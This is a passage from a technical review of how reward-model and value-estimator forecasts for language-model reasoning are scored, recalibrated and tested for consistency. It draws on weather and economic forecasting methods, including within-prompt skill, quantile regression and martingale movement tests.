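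The best straight-line correction would remove both losses and leave a skill of r², or 0.81. Squaring a correlation therefore gives the skill an estimator could reach with such a correction. The correlations from Quamar and colleagues give 0.26 after the first block and 0.94 after the third. Each lead time may need its own correction, since reliability can change from one reasoning step to the next.

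### Skill from the prompt and skill from the response

Suppose a model succeeds on one prompt 90% of the time and on another 10%. An estimator forecasts the prompt's success rate for every response, whatever the response contains. If the two prompts have equal numbers of responses, its Brier score is 0.09. Always forecasting the base rate of 0.50 scores 0.25, so the estimator's skill is 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64. Its AUC is 0.90 and its correlation with the outcomes is 0.80.

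The estimator cannot help a decoder choose between two responses to the same prompt, even though these results would be impressive in any of the studies above. On the harder prompt, using its estimates to pick one of two responses would succeed 10% of the time, the same as picking at random. An estimator that always identified a successful response would raise this to 19%.

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, described the same problem in meteorology. They imagined a planet with two islands. Temperatures on each island vary randomly around a fixed average, and each forecast is a random draw from that island's distribution. The event to predict is a temperature above zero. When the islands have the same average, the forecasts have no skill. As one island becomes warmer and the other colder, the usual scores rise and eventually approach perfection, even though the forecasts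 still contain no information beyond each island's normal climate. The scores rise because the reference forecast is a single base rate for both islands, which is wrong for each of them once their averages differ.

Hamill and Juras found the same effect in 25 winters of real forecasts of whether more than 5 mm of rain would fall in a day at points across the United States. The equitable threat score, which counts correct forecasts of an event after allowing for those expected by chance, was about 0.415 when calculated from all locations together. It fell to about 0.28 when they divided the locations into six groups by how often such rain occurred and averaged the groups' scores.

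Pooling prompts can distort a whole skill curve in the same way. For example, an estimator might give the exact value of every prefix for the two earlier prompts, which have success rates of 0.9 and 0.1. Halfway through, 80% of the responses to the easier prompt might have a value of 0.98 and the rest 0.58. For the harder prompt, 80% might have a value of 0.02 and the rest 0.42.

| Point in the response | Pooled skill | Skill within prompts |
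|---|---|---|
| Before the first token | 0.64 | 0 |
| Halfway | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| Finished and graded | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Within each prompt, the first half of the response removes more than a quarter of the remaining error, and only this within-prompt skill can help a decoder choose between responses. In the pooled figures, the first half appears to add little because most of the information appears to be available at the start.

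Among the correlation studies, only Sun and colleagues clearly calculated their results within prompts. *TreeBoN* used a single prompt, which avoids pooling but makes its result hard to generalise. Horvitz and colleagues generated one response per problem, so some of their correlation may reflect differences in problem difficulty. Quamar and colleagues do not state whether they pooled their 50 prompts. If they did, the correlation of 0.51 after one block may partly reflect differences between prompts that the reward model could detect from the question alone.

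### What can a probe detect after four tokens?

In David's study, a linear probe predicted success with an AUC of 0.84 after four tokens of reasoning. David concludes that the model develops an internal assessment of its own success almost immediately.

A simpler explanation is that the probe detects how hard the problem is. After four tokens, the model has written almost nothing, but it has already processed the whole question, and its internal states, which the probe takes as input, can carry information about the question. Balancing the sample with 750 easy problems and 750 hard ones doesn't remove the effect of difficulty. The two groups resemble the two islands, especially as the study left out the middle difficulty level. The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a forecast based only on the easy or hard label would have an AUC of about 0.77.

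David also reports that between tokens 4 and 32, the AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.84 within the easy group and from 0.72 to 0.76 within the hard group. The probe therefore detected more than whether a problem was labeled easy or hard. But problems within a group also vary in difficulty, and the model wrote only one response to each, so the results don't show whether the probe detected promising responses or easier problems. Holding back a fifth of the data also leaves only about 150 test problems per group, which gives each AUC at token 4 a standard error of roughly 0.05.

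The most useful comparison would be with a question-only probe, which makes its prediction before the model writes anything. David describes 2025 work by Cencerrado and colleagues in which such probes predicted success better than chance on trivia questions but did less well on maths. That might suggest that the first few tokens add something important, but testing this would require both kinds of probe to use the same model and the same problems. David instead compares the probe with the uncertainty of the next token and the length of the prefix, which together reached an AUC of only 0.59 at token 8. Neither is a good measure of a problem's difficulty, so beating them does not show that the signal comes from the response.

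Even if the signal comes entirely from the question, it can be useful. A system could use it to send hard problems to a stronger model or allow more attempts. The signal would not help choose which attempt to continue.

### How to measure skill within prompts

For guided decoding, the main curve should show skill within prompts. Hamill and Juras recommend scoring groups with similar base rates separately, and for text each prompt can be its own group. Adapting one of their formulas gives

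within-prompt skill = 1 − (average Brier score) / (average of p(1 − p) over prompts)

where p is the base model's success rate on each prompt and every prompt has the same number of responses. An estimator that only repeats p has a skill of zero. The analyst calculates this at each chosen fraction of the response and plots the pooled skill beside it. The gap between the two curves shows how much of the apparent skill comes from differences between prompts.

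Hamill and Juras also describe calculating a skill score for each group and then averaging the scores. This gives every group equal weight, but it can be very unstable for text. If the model solves a prompt 99% of the time and the estimator always gives 0.89, the skill for that prompt is −1.01, even though the estimate is wrong by only 0.10. If the model always succeeds, the skill is undefined. The formula above avoids this by dividing one average by the other, which gives more weight to prompts with uncertain outcomes, where choosing between responses also matters most.

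If the success rates come from the same responses as the evaluation, the reference forecast appears to have less error than it really has, which makes the estimator look worse. With four responses per prompt, the error appears 25% lower. As with rollout noise, a simple correction removes this bias on average. The analyst multiplies the denominator by k/(k − 1), where k is the number of responses per prompt. Another solution is to measure p from separate samples.

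An estimator with low within-prompt skill can still be useful for choosing between responses. Suppose two responses to one prompt have true values of 0.95 and 0.85, but the estimator gives 0.60 and 0.50. Its skill relative to the prompt's success rate of 0.90 is −1.33, yet it ranks the responses correctly. The analyst should therefore also report within-prompt AUC, using only pairs of one success and one failure from the same prompt. For numerical rewards, the equivalent is Kendall's tau within each prompt. Hamill and Juras offer another option, defining the event so that it is equally common everywhere. For text, the event could be a final score above the prompt's median.

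Unlike overall skill, these measures require several responses to each prompt. If a prompt has a success rate of 0.9, four responses will include at least one success and one failure only 34% of the time, compared with 57% for eight responses and 81% for sixteen. Choosing prompts of medium difficulty would provide more usable pairs, but the results would then apply only to prompts of that kind. Error bars should still come from resampling whole prompts.

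Hamill and Juras also advise checking that a forecast of the local base rate scores zero before trusting any other result. For text, the analyst can replace every estimate with its prompt's separately measured success rate and rerun the whole calculation. If the within-prompt curve rises above zero by more than sampling error, the method is still counting differences between prompts as skill.

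## How reliable are current estimators, and does recalibration help?

The process reward models that researchers have checked as forecasts mostly overestimate the chance of success. Park and colleagues published the most detailed measurements. They tested six small language models on MATH-500 and on 60 harder problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Each model wrote solutions, then continued them eight times from every reasoning step. Park and colleagues compared the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model, with the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

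Park and colleagues then retrained the process reward model on rollouts from 500 other problems, using a method explained below. Each cell gives the error before and after this retraining.

| Completing model | MATH-500 Brier | MATH-500 ECE | AIME Brier | AIME ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.24 → 0.07 | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.19 → 0.003 | 0.24 → 0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.20 → 0.12 | 0.24 → 0.15 | 0.23 → 0.04 | 0.28 → 0.08 |
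| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.15 → 0.13 | 0.16 → 0.14 | 0.33 → 0.07 | 0.40 → 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.10 → 0.08 | 0.10 → 0.09 | 0.29 → 0.07 | 0.35 → 0.10 |
| R1-Llama 8B | 0.16 → 0.09 | 0.13 → 0.09 | 0.38 → 0.08 | 0.48 → 0.08 |
| R1-Qwen 7B | 0.15 → 0.08 | 0.11 → 0.09 | 0.41 → 0.07 | 0.51 → 0.07 |

The last two models are versions of Llama and Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model.

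These Brier scores compare estimates with rollout frequencies instead of single outcomes, so they are lower than those in earlier examples. With eight rollouts, a perfect estimator would score at most 0.031. Before retraining, overestimates accounted for 71% to 92% of the squared error on MATH-500 and at least 96% on AIME.

Park and colleagues conclude that overestimation is worse for weaker models and harder problems. The MATH-500 results fit the claim about weaker models, but on AIME the weakest model had the smallest ECE and R1-Qwen the largest. A variant of ECE that weights every score range equally reverses the AIME order, with 0.49 for the weakest model and 0.37 for R1-Qwen. This is probably because few of the weakest model's prefixes received high scores, but those scores were far too high.

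R1-Qwen solves about 14% of the AIME problems, so always forecasting 0.14 would give a squared error of at most about 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.12. The original process reward model's error was 0.41, more than three times that. The retrained version's error was 0.07, but the paper does not report the constant forecast's actual error, so we don't know how much, if at all, the retrained model improves on it. Llama 3.2 1B solves 0.4% of the problems, so always forecasting zero would give an error of at most about 0.004. Retraining reduced the error for this model from 0.19 to 0.003, which requires almost no ability to tell one prefix from another.

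The histograms for Math-Shepherd, another process reward model, also show mostly overestimates. A third, ReasonEval, was closer to reliable before any correction.

### Estimator error and a change of completing model

A process reward model reads the problem and the steps so far, but it has no information about which model will finish the response. If its training labels came from a strong model's rollouts, its scores will tend to be too high for a weaker one. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate this effect from the estimator's own mistakes:

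estimate − V₂ = (estimate − V₁) + (V₁ − V₂)

V₁ is the prefix's value when the model that produced the training rollouts finishes the response, and V₂ is its value when the model in use finishes it. Suppose the estimate is 0.8, the first model succeeds 70% of the time (V₁ = 0.7), and the second succeeds 40% of the time (V₂ = 0.4). The estimate is then 0.4 too high, with 0.1 of the error coming from the estimator and 0.3 from the change of model. More training data from the first model could remove only the 0.1. If the second model were stronger than the first, the two errors could partly cancel.

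Qiao and colleagues looked for both effects in problems that combine images and text. They trained an estimator on labelled prefixes, leaving out one set of geometry problems. Its errors on new problems from a source included in training were centred on zero but varied. Its errors were much larger on the omitted geometry set. The reference rollouts in both tests came with the dataset, so the researchers attribute these errors to the estimator.

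The paper studies the change of model using new rollouts from InternVL2.5-2B, a weak 2-billion-parameter model, with 16 rollouts per prefix. The estimates were now too high on average for a familiar type of problem, and more so for MathVision, an unfamiliar benchmark. The paper shows these errors as histograms without giving averages.

The second test measures the total error, not V₁ − V₂. MathVision was an unfamiliar benchmark, and the completing model was also weaker, so either difference could explain the larger bias. Running both models from the same prefixes would directly measure the effect of changing the completing model.

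The distinction also applies to Park and colleagues' results. Zhang and colleagues developed the Qwen process reward model to judge whether steps are correct, so some of the measured overestimation comes from using its score for a purpose it was not trained for.

### What a fixed correction can do

The simplest form of recalibration leaves the estimator unchanged and passes its scores through a fixed function. Temperature scaling, for example, has one adjustable number, T. A process reward model typically computes one number for "good" and one for "bad", then converts them into a probability. Temperature scaling divides both numbers by T before the conversion, and values of T above 1 pull the probability towards 0.5.

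Temperature scaling cannot correct an estimator that is too optimistic at every level. In the earlier example of 100 responses, forecasts of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 had success rates of 0.70, 0.40 and 0.10. A temperature of 2.59 turns 0.9 into 0.70, but it leaves 0.5 unchanged and raises 0.2 to 0.37, further from the actual rate of 0.10.

Platt scaling adds a second number that shifts all the scores up or down. With suitable values, it corrects the first two forecasts exactly and changes the third to 0.23. Isotonic regression, the method behind the CORP diagrams, can fit any function that never decreases, so it can match all three success rates. It needs more data, however, because the fitted steps can follow chance variation. Histogram binning replaces each score with the success rate of its bin.

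Temperature scaling with a positive T, Platt scaling with a positive slope and isotonic regression are all monotone. They never reverse the order of two scores, so they cannot correct a wrong ranking. Suppose 100 prefixes with a score of 0.9 succeed 30% of the time, and 100 with a score of 0.6 succeed 60% of the time. Isotonic regression gives all 200 a forecast of 0.45, which is reliable but has no resolution. Histogram binning could reverse the two groups if they were in separate bins, but no function of the score alone can separate two prefixes with the same score.

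When Park and colleagues used ReasonEval to choose the best of 64 solutions by Qwen2.5 7B, 75.0% of the chosen solutions were correct, compared with 79.9% of solutions picked at random. Recalibrating the scores with a strictly increasing function would not change the choices, because it would keep the solutions in the same order.

Corrections can also fail on problems that differ from those used to fit them. Park and colleagues found that temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning often helped weak models on MATH-500, where nearly all the scores were too high, but usually worked poorly on AIME. When Qiao and colleagues tested the three methods on four image-and-text benchmarks, their average Brier scores were between 0.24 and 0.28. A standard process reward model without correction scored better, at 0.21. That model had more training data, so the comparison is not exact,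 but the corrections did not transfer well to the new problems.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* reports better results for a language model that judges whether each step is correct. Correcting the model's estimates with 100 labels reduced its step-level ECE from 0.073 to 0.011. A separate two-parameter Platt correction, fitted only on maths problems, also worked in other domains except code. One possible reason is that a step's correctness does not depend on which model finishes the response.

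### Quantile regression and the need for a lower bound

The method that Park and colleagues propose changes the estimator itself, so it can use more than the original score. It has four steps:

1. The completing model writes eight solutions to each of 500 problems from the MATH training set.
2. The same model writes eight rollouts from each prefix, and the share of correct answers becomes the training label.
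3. Three outputs replace the estimator's single score. They predict the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success probability and initially all equal the original score.
4. Training adjusts these outputs and a small number of added parameters using the quantile loss. For the 10% quantile, an overestimate costs nine times as much as an equally large underestimate.

Unlike a monotone correction, the retrained estimator can use the type of question and the position in the solution to give different forecasts to prefixes that originally had the same score. On the image-and-text benchmarks, Qiao and colleagues found that quantile regression had an average Brier score of 0.17, better than all three fixed corrections.

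The low quantile is useful for deciding how many solutions to attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. To have at least one success with probability C, a system needs

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number. For C = 0.95, p = 0.5 requires 5 attempts and p = 0.2 requires 14. If the estimator gives 0.5 when the true value is 0.2, the system makes only 5 attempts and has a 67% chance of at least one success. Overestimation therefore leaves hard problems with too few attempts.

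Even a perfectly reliable estimate can lead to too few attempts. Suppose half the cases with an estimate of 0.5 have a true value of 0.8 and the other half have 0.2. The average is correct, but 5 attempts give an overall success rate of only 84%, because the gain in the easy cases is smaller than the loss in the hard ones. Park and colleagues therefore use the 10% quantile as an approximate lower bound, which should be above the true value in only 10% of cases. Ma and colleagues instead choose the smallest N for which the chance of success, averaged over the whole predicted distribution, reaches C.

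| Basis for choosing N (C = 0.95) | N | Success if p = 0.8 | Success if p = 0.2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, 0.5 | 5 | 99.97% | 67% | 84% |
| Whole distribution | 11 | Nearly 100% | 91% | 96% |
| Lower bound, 0.2 | 14 | Nearly 100% | 96% | 98% |

Using the whole distribution takes fewer attempts and still reaches the target on average. The lower bound reaches it in the hard cases too.

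*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* offers another way to obtain a distribution. Its estimator predicts a mean and a concentration, which together define a beta distribution over probabilities from 0 to 1. At the same mean of 0.5, a concentration of 4 gives a 10% quantile of about 0.20, while a concentration of 100 gives about 0.44. With C = 0.95, these lower bounds would require 14 and 6 attempts, respectively.

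Park and colleagues prove that choosing N from a lower quantile gives an overall success rate of at least C × (1 − β), where β is the chance that the bound is too high. With C = 0.99 and β = 0.1, this is about 89%. The proof assumes unlimited attempts, new questions from the same source as the calibration data, and a selector that always finds a correct answer when there is one. Depending on the validation data, β can exceed the nominal 10%.

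### Effects on accuracy and compute

Park and colleagues call this approach instance-adaptive scaling. In their main test, a system could make up to 64 attempts per question, with C = 0.99. It set the number of attempts before generating any text, using a forecast from the question alone. The original Qwen process reward model then selected the final answer from the attempts.

Without recalibration, the system averaged only 1.04 attempts per MATH-500 question. The formula gives a single attempt only when the estimate is at least 0.99, so the process reward model must have scored almost every question that high. The average was the same for all six completing models because the estimator's only input was the question. Accuracy was no better than with one ordinary attempt.

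Recalibration made the number of attempts depend on the completing model. On MATH-500, Llama 3.2 1B averaged 41 attempts and solved 46.2% of the problems, compared with 47.6% with all 64 attempts and 22.6% with one. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 15 attempts and solved 83.7%, compared with 85.4% with all 64. Across the six models, the system used 23% to 64% of the full budget of 64 attempts per question and lost 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points of accuracy. A comparison with a fixed budget that has the same average number of attempts would better show how much of the benefit comes from adapting to each question.

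On AIME, the recalibrated estimates were so low that the system used at least 91% of the budget for every model. With C = 0.99, any lower bound below about 0.07 requires more than 64 attempts. R1-Qwen's accuracy fell from 26.7% to 18.0% with 96% of the budget, while Qwen2.5 7B's rose from 11.7% to 18.9% with 91%. The fixed-budget accuracies are all multiples of 1/60, which suggests a single run on 60 problems, so chance probably explains much of these changes.

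Recalibrating Math-Shepherd helped some models but not others. It raised Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 32.1% to 36.3%, but increased the average number of attempts from 5.5 to 41. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell slightly, from 84.4% to 83.5%, even though its average number of attempts rose from 5.5 to 6.7. The uncorrected estimates were already adequate for choosing how many attempts Qwen should make.

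The same formula can set the number of continuations in beam search. If a system keeps eight prefixes and their lowest bound is 0.2, a target of C = 0.95 requires 14 continuations in total, or two per prefix when rounded up. On MATH-500, R1-Qwen solved 82.8% of problems with the full search and 87.4% with an adaptive search that used 37% as many generations. But Park and colleagues ran each beam search only once, and applied it only every fifth step to save time. They also fitted the correction to unguided solutions, whereas beam search keeps the highest-scoring prefixes, whose scores are more likely to be overestimates.

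### Two later attempts to improve reliability

Quantile regression predicts each quantile separately, so its predicted 60% quantile can be lower than its 50% quantile, which is impossible for a real distribution. Ma and colleagues address this by learning a single function that gives every quantile in the correct order. Their method uses optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another while moving probability mass as little as possible.

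On AIME, this reduced the Qwen process reward model's Brier score by an average of 66%, compared with 47% for quantile regression. This version of quantile regression was weaker than the original because it added one layer to stored internal states instead of retraining the estimator. After the new correction, ECE was still between 0.30 and 0.42 for five of the six completing models. The MATH-500 results include data used to fit the correction, so the AIME results are a better guide to performance on new problems.

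Published error figures can depend heavily on the set-up. For R1-Qwen on AIME, Ma and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.72 before correction, while Park and colleagues report 0.41, although both used the same process reward model and the later paper took its prefixes from the earlier one's public dataset. The new correction can also increase the error. With ReasonEval and Qwen2.5 7B, it raised the Brier score on MATH-500 from 0.14 to 0.22. Ma and colleagues note that their method depends on how well the original process reward model ranks prefixes.

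Qiao and colleagues propose a more cautious estimator, BayesianPRM. It has 20 prediction heads, small networks that share one language model and each give an estimate. Another network uses the prefix to give more weight to the heads likely to be accurate. It learns these weights from success counts on data not used to train the heads. The system then multiplies each head's weight by exp(−estimate/0.05), which favours lower estimates, and rescales the weights to sum to 1.

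Suppose two heads have equal weights and give estimates of 0.8 and 0.6. This adjustment gives the lower one 98% of the weight, so the combined estimate is 0.604. If the estimates are 0.80 and 0.78, the combined estimate is 0.788. The correction is therefore larger when the heads disagree more.

Disagreement between heads is a reasonable sign of the estimator's error, but it does not directly reflect a change in the model that completes the response. If every head gives 0.8 because the training rollouts came from a strong model, the combined estimate stays at 0.8 even if a weaker model completes the response and succeeds only 40% of the time.

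On the four image-and-text benchmarks, the method reduced the average Brier score from 0.209 for a standard process reward model to 0.173. It also reduced ECE from 0.257 to 0.186, which is still large. Accuracy when choosing the best of 16 responses rose from 55.0% to 56.5%.

A second experiment suggests that using rollouts from the right model matters at least as much. Qiao and colleagues retrained the weighting network on labels from the completing model used in the tests, and BayesianPRM's average Brier score fell from 0.173 to 0.123. That improvement is larger than BayesianPRM's original gain over the standard process reward model. The change of labels appears to be the main difference between the two experiments.

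### Reliability by step and corrections by lead time

Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, found that one measure of confidence became less reliable as the model got closer to its answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct attempted 300 school maths problems, and Zhao converted the average log-probability of the tokens in each step into a confidence between 0 and 1. Compared with the correctness of the final answer, this confidence had an ECE of 0.186 at the first step and 0.312 at the eighth.

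At the first step, confidence ranged only from 0.802 to 0.818. All 300 values fell in the same bin, so the ECE was just the average confidence minus the model's accuracy (0.816 − 0.630 = 0.186). Zhao reports that average confidence stayed nearly constant at later steps, so an ECE of 0.312 at the eighth step implies that the model solved about half the problems whose solutions ran that long. Longer solutions probably came from harder problems, so the rise in ECE, like the decline in David's probe accuracy, may only reflect which problems remained.

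The eighth step also had very few cases (42 problems in one of the paper's tables and 25 in another), so its success rate has a standard error of 0.08 to 0.10. Zhao reports a rank correlation of 0.27 between step and ECE, which is not significant (p = 0.45). That correlation does not match the listed ECE values, which never fall from one step to the next and would give a correlation close to 1. The study therefore does not establish whether reliability changes with lead time. Its confidence measure was also never trained to predict success.

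Park et al., Ma et al. and Qiao et al. all evaluated prefixes from different steps together, so their main results do not show whether recalibration works equally well early and late in a response. In statistical post-processing, weather forecasters use past forecasts and outcomes to fit a correction, such as a + b × forecast. By contrast, they typically fit a and b separately for each lead time, because a model's errors one day ahead differ from its errors ten days ahead.

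The same approach could help with reward estimates. Suppose a score of 0.8 corresponds to a 50% success rate early in a response and 76% near the end. If both stages have equally many prefixes with this score, a single correction would turn 0.8 into 0.63, which is 0.13 too high for early prefixes and 0.13 too low for late ones. A system that abandons responses scoring below 0.55 would then keep the early prefixes, even though their true chance of success is only 50%.

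Fitting a separate correction for each stage would not reduce the number of prompts available for each fit, because every response can supply one prefix to each stage. A live system does not know how much of the response remains, so it could base the correction on the number of tokens or steps already written, or on the output of a remaining-length predictor like the one Manvi and colleagues train. An analyst should test the corrections on prompts not used to fit them and report reliability and within-prompt skill at each stage.

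A new base model can make any of these corrections out of date. Weather centres face the same problem when they upgrade a forecasting model, and often rerun the new version on past dates to collect data for new corrections. The equivalent for text is to generate new rollouts. With 20 steps per solution, the quantile regression recipe requires 500 × 8 × 20 × 8 = 640,000 completions for each base model. A correction with only two numbers per stage could be fitted with far fewer completions, but it could not improve the ranking of prefixes within a stage.

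## Do successive estimates for one response fit together?

Correcting an estimator separately at each stage of a response can make it reliable at every lead time, but its successive estimates for the same response may still contradict one another. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 400 maths prompts once each, and an estimator makes one forecast after the model sets up the equation and another after it does the algebra. The later forecast depends only on the algebra, as it might with a process reward model that mainly scores the latest step.

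| Set-up | Algebra | Early forecast | Late forecast | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Clean | 0.7 | 0.7 | 90 of 100 |
| Sound | Flawed | 0.7 | 0.3 | 50 of 100 |
| Weak | Clean | 0.3 | 0.7 | 50 of 100 |
| Weak | Flawed | 0.3 | 0.3 | 10 of 100 |

Of the 200 responses with an early forecast of 0.7, 140 succeed, as do 140 of the 200 with a late forecast of 0.7. The forecasts of 0.3 are also well calibrated. But the late forecast averages 0.5 whether the early one was 0.7 or 0.3, so the estimator predictably lowers its high early forecasts and raises its low ones by an average of 0.2. Both the early and late forecasts have a Brier score of 0.21, while a forecast that used the set-up and the algebra together would score 0.17.

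Forecasts can have this fault even when their skill curve improves with time. In *Efficient probability sequences*, Regnier (2014) constructs two forecasting systems that are reliable at both of their lead times and have the same Brier scores, 0.240 early and 0.160 late. After an early forecast of 0.6, the late forecasts average 0.6 in one system but 0.44 in the other. In the second system, combining each late forecast with the early one would improve the late score to 0.149. Any weighted sum of the scores at separate lead times is the same for both systems, including weighted totals of the general kind that Raghu and colleagues use for language model agents.

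### Why true values are consistent

Temporal consistency means that the current estimate equals the expected next estimate. True values always have this property:

E[ V(y(1:h+1)) | y(1:h) ] = V(y(1:h))

This follows from the law of iterated expectations. Averaging the rewards of all rollouts from a prefix gives the same result as grouping the rollouts by next token, averaging within each group, and then averaging the group averages, weighted by group size. In the pens-and-notebooks problem, the values after the bracket step were 0.95 and 0.20, and their weighted average was the earlier value of 0.80. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

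The equation assumes that the base model both writes the next token and finishes the response. Guidance at the bracket step raised the average next value to 0.91, so an analyst should test consistency on unguided text. Looking only at correct responses also raises the average. Among correct solutions to the notebook problem, the average value after the bracket step is also 0.91, so even a perfectly consistent estimator would appear to drift upwards.

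Whether successive estimates fit together also depends on which value they target. Tilted values are consistent under the base model because they are averages of exp(r/β), but soft values are inconsistent. For the earlier prefix that earns 0 or 1 with equal chance, the soft value at β = 0.25 was 0.83, but the soft value of the finished response is its reward, which averages 0.50. An exact soft-value estimator would therefore fail a consistency test unless the analyst first converted its outputs to tilted values.

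Successive estimates can be consistent with each other and still be inaccurate. A constant forecast has zero revisions even if it is far from the base rate. An estimator that is 0.1 too high throughout a response can also have unpredictable revisions until the final grade arrives. A full test must therefore include the final grade as the last value in the sequence.

In text generation, an analyst can test the estimate at a single prefix by sampling many possible next steps and comparing their average estimate with the current one. If the current estimate is 0.80 and 50 next steps have estimates that average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.30, the gap is 2.4 standard errors. The test needs 50 short continuations instead of 50 complete ones, and it doesn't need grades. Some training methods penalise this gap directly.

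### Testing whether revisions are predictable

Economists developed the basic test for forecasts that consist of a single number. In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) called a forecast weakly efficient if it contains all the information in earlier forecasts. Revisions should then average zero and be uncorrelated with earlier revisions. The correlation was positive in 50 of 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, meaning that upward revisions tended to follow upward revisions.

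Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) examined about 1,200 adjustments to forecasts made between 1978 and 1982 and found that forecasters processed shocks slowly, in a pattern consistent with an aversion to large, rapid changes. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, model this habit with a forecaster who moves only halfway from the previous forecast to the best current one. If a response's value rises from 0.40 to 0.80 and stays there, a reward estimator that did this would give 0.40, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.75. Its revisions of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 all have the same sign.

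A negative correlation between successive changes in the estimate suggests overreaction. In *TreeBoN*, a reward-model score fell and then partly recovered, which may be an example. If scores regularly recovered like this, an analyst could use a fall to predict a later rise.

Random error also makes successive revisions negatively correlated, because an estimate that is too high by chance raises one revision and lowers the next. Suppose the true value changes unpredictably and each estimate has an independent error, with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.05 respectively. The correlation between successive revisions is then −0.0025/(0.01 + 2 × 0.0025), or about −0.17. In this case the estimator really is inconsistent, and averaging its latest estimates might make it more accurate.

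A response may have only a few estimates, so the analyst needs to combine many responses. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) pools economic forecasts across events for the same reason. The analyst could correlate the revision between tokens 100 and 200 with the revision between 200 and 300. With 1,000 independent prompts, the correlation would have a standard error of roughly 0.03. Error bars should again come from resampling prompts.

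### How far should an estimate move?

Consistency also determines how much an estimate should move in total. Let p₀ be the first estimate of a 0-or-1 reward, p₁ the next, and so on until p_T, which is the outcome. For each revision,

E[ (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)² ] = E[ pₜ₊₁² ] − E[ pₜ² ]

because the expected value of pₜ₊₁ is pₜ, whatever the history. When the analyst adds up all the revisions, the intermediate terms cancel and leave E[p_T²] − p₀². The outcome is 0 or 1, so it equals its own square, and its expected value is p₀. The result is

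expected sum of squared revisions = p₀(1 − p₀)

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, call this sum movement and use the identity to test whether people and algorithms update their beliefs rationally. The identity holds for any number of estimates, whenever the information arrives. In the notebook problem, the expected squared revision is 0.09 at the bracket step and 0.07 from there to the grade, which add up to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The expected Brier score also improves by 0.09 at the bracket step, from 0.16 to 0.07. For a consistent estimator, the expected squared revision always equals the improvement in the expected Brier score.

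The estimator in the opening table fails this test. Its Brier score is 0.21 at both points, but its estimates move by an average of 0.08 between them. Adding this to the final Brier score gives a total movement of 0.29, while the first forecasts imply a total of 0.21.

The estimates for one response provide almost no evidence about whether an estimator is consistent. For example, the estimates 0.5, 0.8, 0.4, 0.7 and the outcome 1 have squared revisions of 0.09, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.09, which sum to 0.43. The expected sum is 0.25, but a consistent estimator will often produce one as high as 0.43. Augenblick and Rabin prove that the sum for a consistent sequence starting at 0.5 exceeds about 2.07 in at most 5% of cases, and their numerical work suggests that the true 5% threshold is closer to 1.31.

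Very small movement is even harder to interpret. Suppose a 40-step solution has a 50% chance of success, each step has the same small chance of a fatal error, and the estimator detects an error immediately. In a solution without errors, the estimate rises steadily from 0.5 to 1, and its total movement is only 0.0065. Failed solutions bring the average movement up to the expected level because each contains a large drop. An analyst who saw only one successful solution might wrongly conclude that the estimator was too slow to react.

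Averages over many responses are much more informative. For consistent sequences that start at 0.5, Augenblick and Rabin's variance bound implies a standard deviation of at most 0.56 per response, so the average over 400 independent responses would have a standard error of at most 0.03. In their data on nearly 300 geopolitical events, forecasters' probabilities moved about 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. The probabilities from an algorithm for predicting baseball games moved slightly too little.

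Small errors can add up to a large excess of movement. If an estimator makes independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 at each of 40 steps, they add about 0.20 to the expected movement, almost doubling the correct total for a response that starts at 0.5. The same errors would barely affect the Brier score at any single step. The test cannot detect errors in a revision that starts from exactly 0.5, because the difference between movement and uncertainty reduction is always zero there. It can also miss errors that cancel because they are in opposite directions.

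For a numerical reward, p₀(1 − p₀) no longer gives the expected sum of squared revisions, because the mean reward does not determine the variance. The analyst can instead compare the average sum of squared revisions with the average squared error of the first estimate. The two are equal for a consistent sequence that ends in the actual reward.

### Threshold probabilities and a basketball example

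Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, offer another approach for numerical outcomes. From each forecast distribution, they take the probability that the outcome will be at or below a fixed threshold, such as the probability that a letter's reward will be at most 0.7. These probabilities should form a martingale. If the threshold is the 75% quantile of the first forecast, their expected movement is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875.

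Foster and Stine recommend plotting later probabilities against earlier ones. The points should cluster around the diagonal, and a regression of the revisions on the earlier probabilities should show no relationship. The total movement of the probabilities provides a separate check.

One test of this used basketball scores recorded every 15 seconds. A simple model predicted the winner from the score difference and which team was at home. It treated a five-point lead in the first quarter like the same lead with ten seconds left, so its early probabilities swung too much. A second model gave the score more weight as the game went on. Each sequence started at 0.5, so movement should average 0.25 if the estimates fit together. Over 1,161 test games, the simple model averaged 0.437 and the second 0.377. A value estimator would have the same fault as the simple model if it reacted as strongly to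 an early mistake, which the language model can still correct, as to one in the final line.

Foster and Stine then applied their "martingale filter" to the better model. The filter splits each forecast into the contributions of successive pieces of news, then gives each piece the same weight in all later forecasts. Movement fell to 0.253, and the mean squared error improved slightly, from 0.1598 to 0.1589. The filter sometimes gives probabilities below 0 or above 1. It would also need changes for text, because every game in the data lasted 48 minutes, while responses vary in length.

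### Wilkinson and Ferro's test for whole distributions

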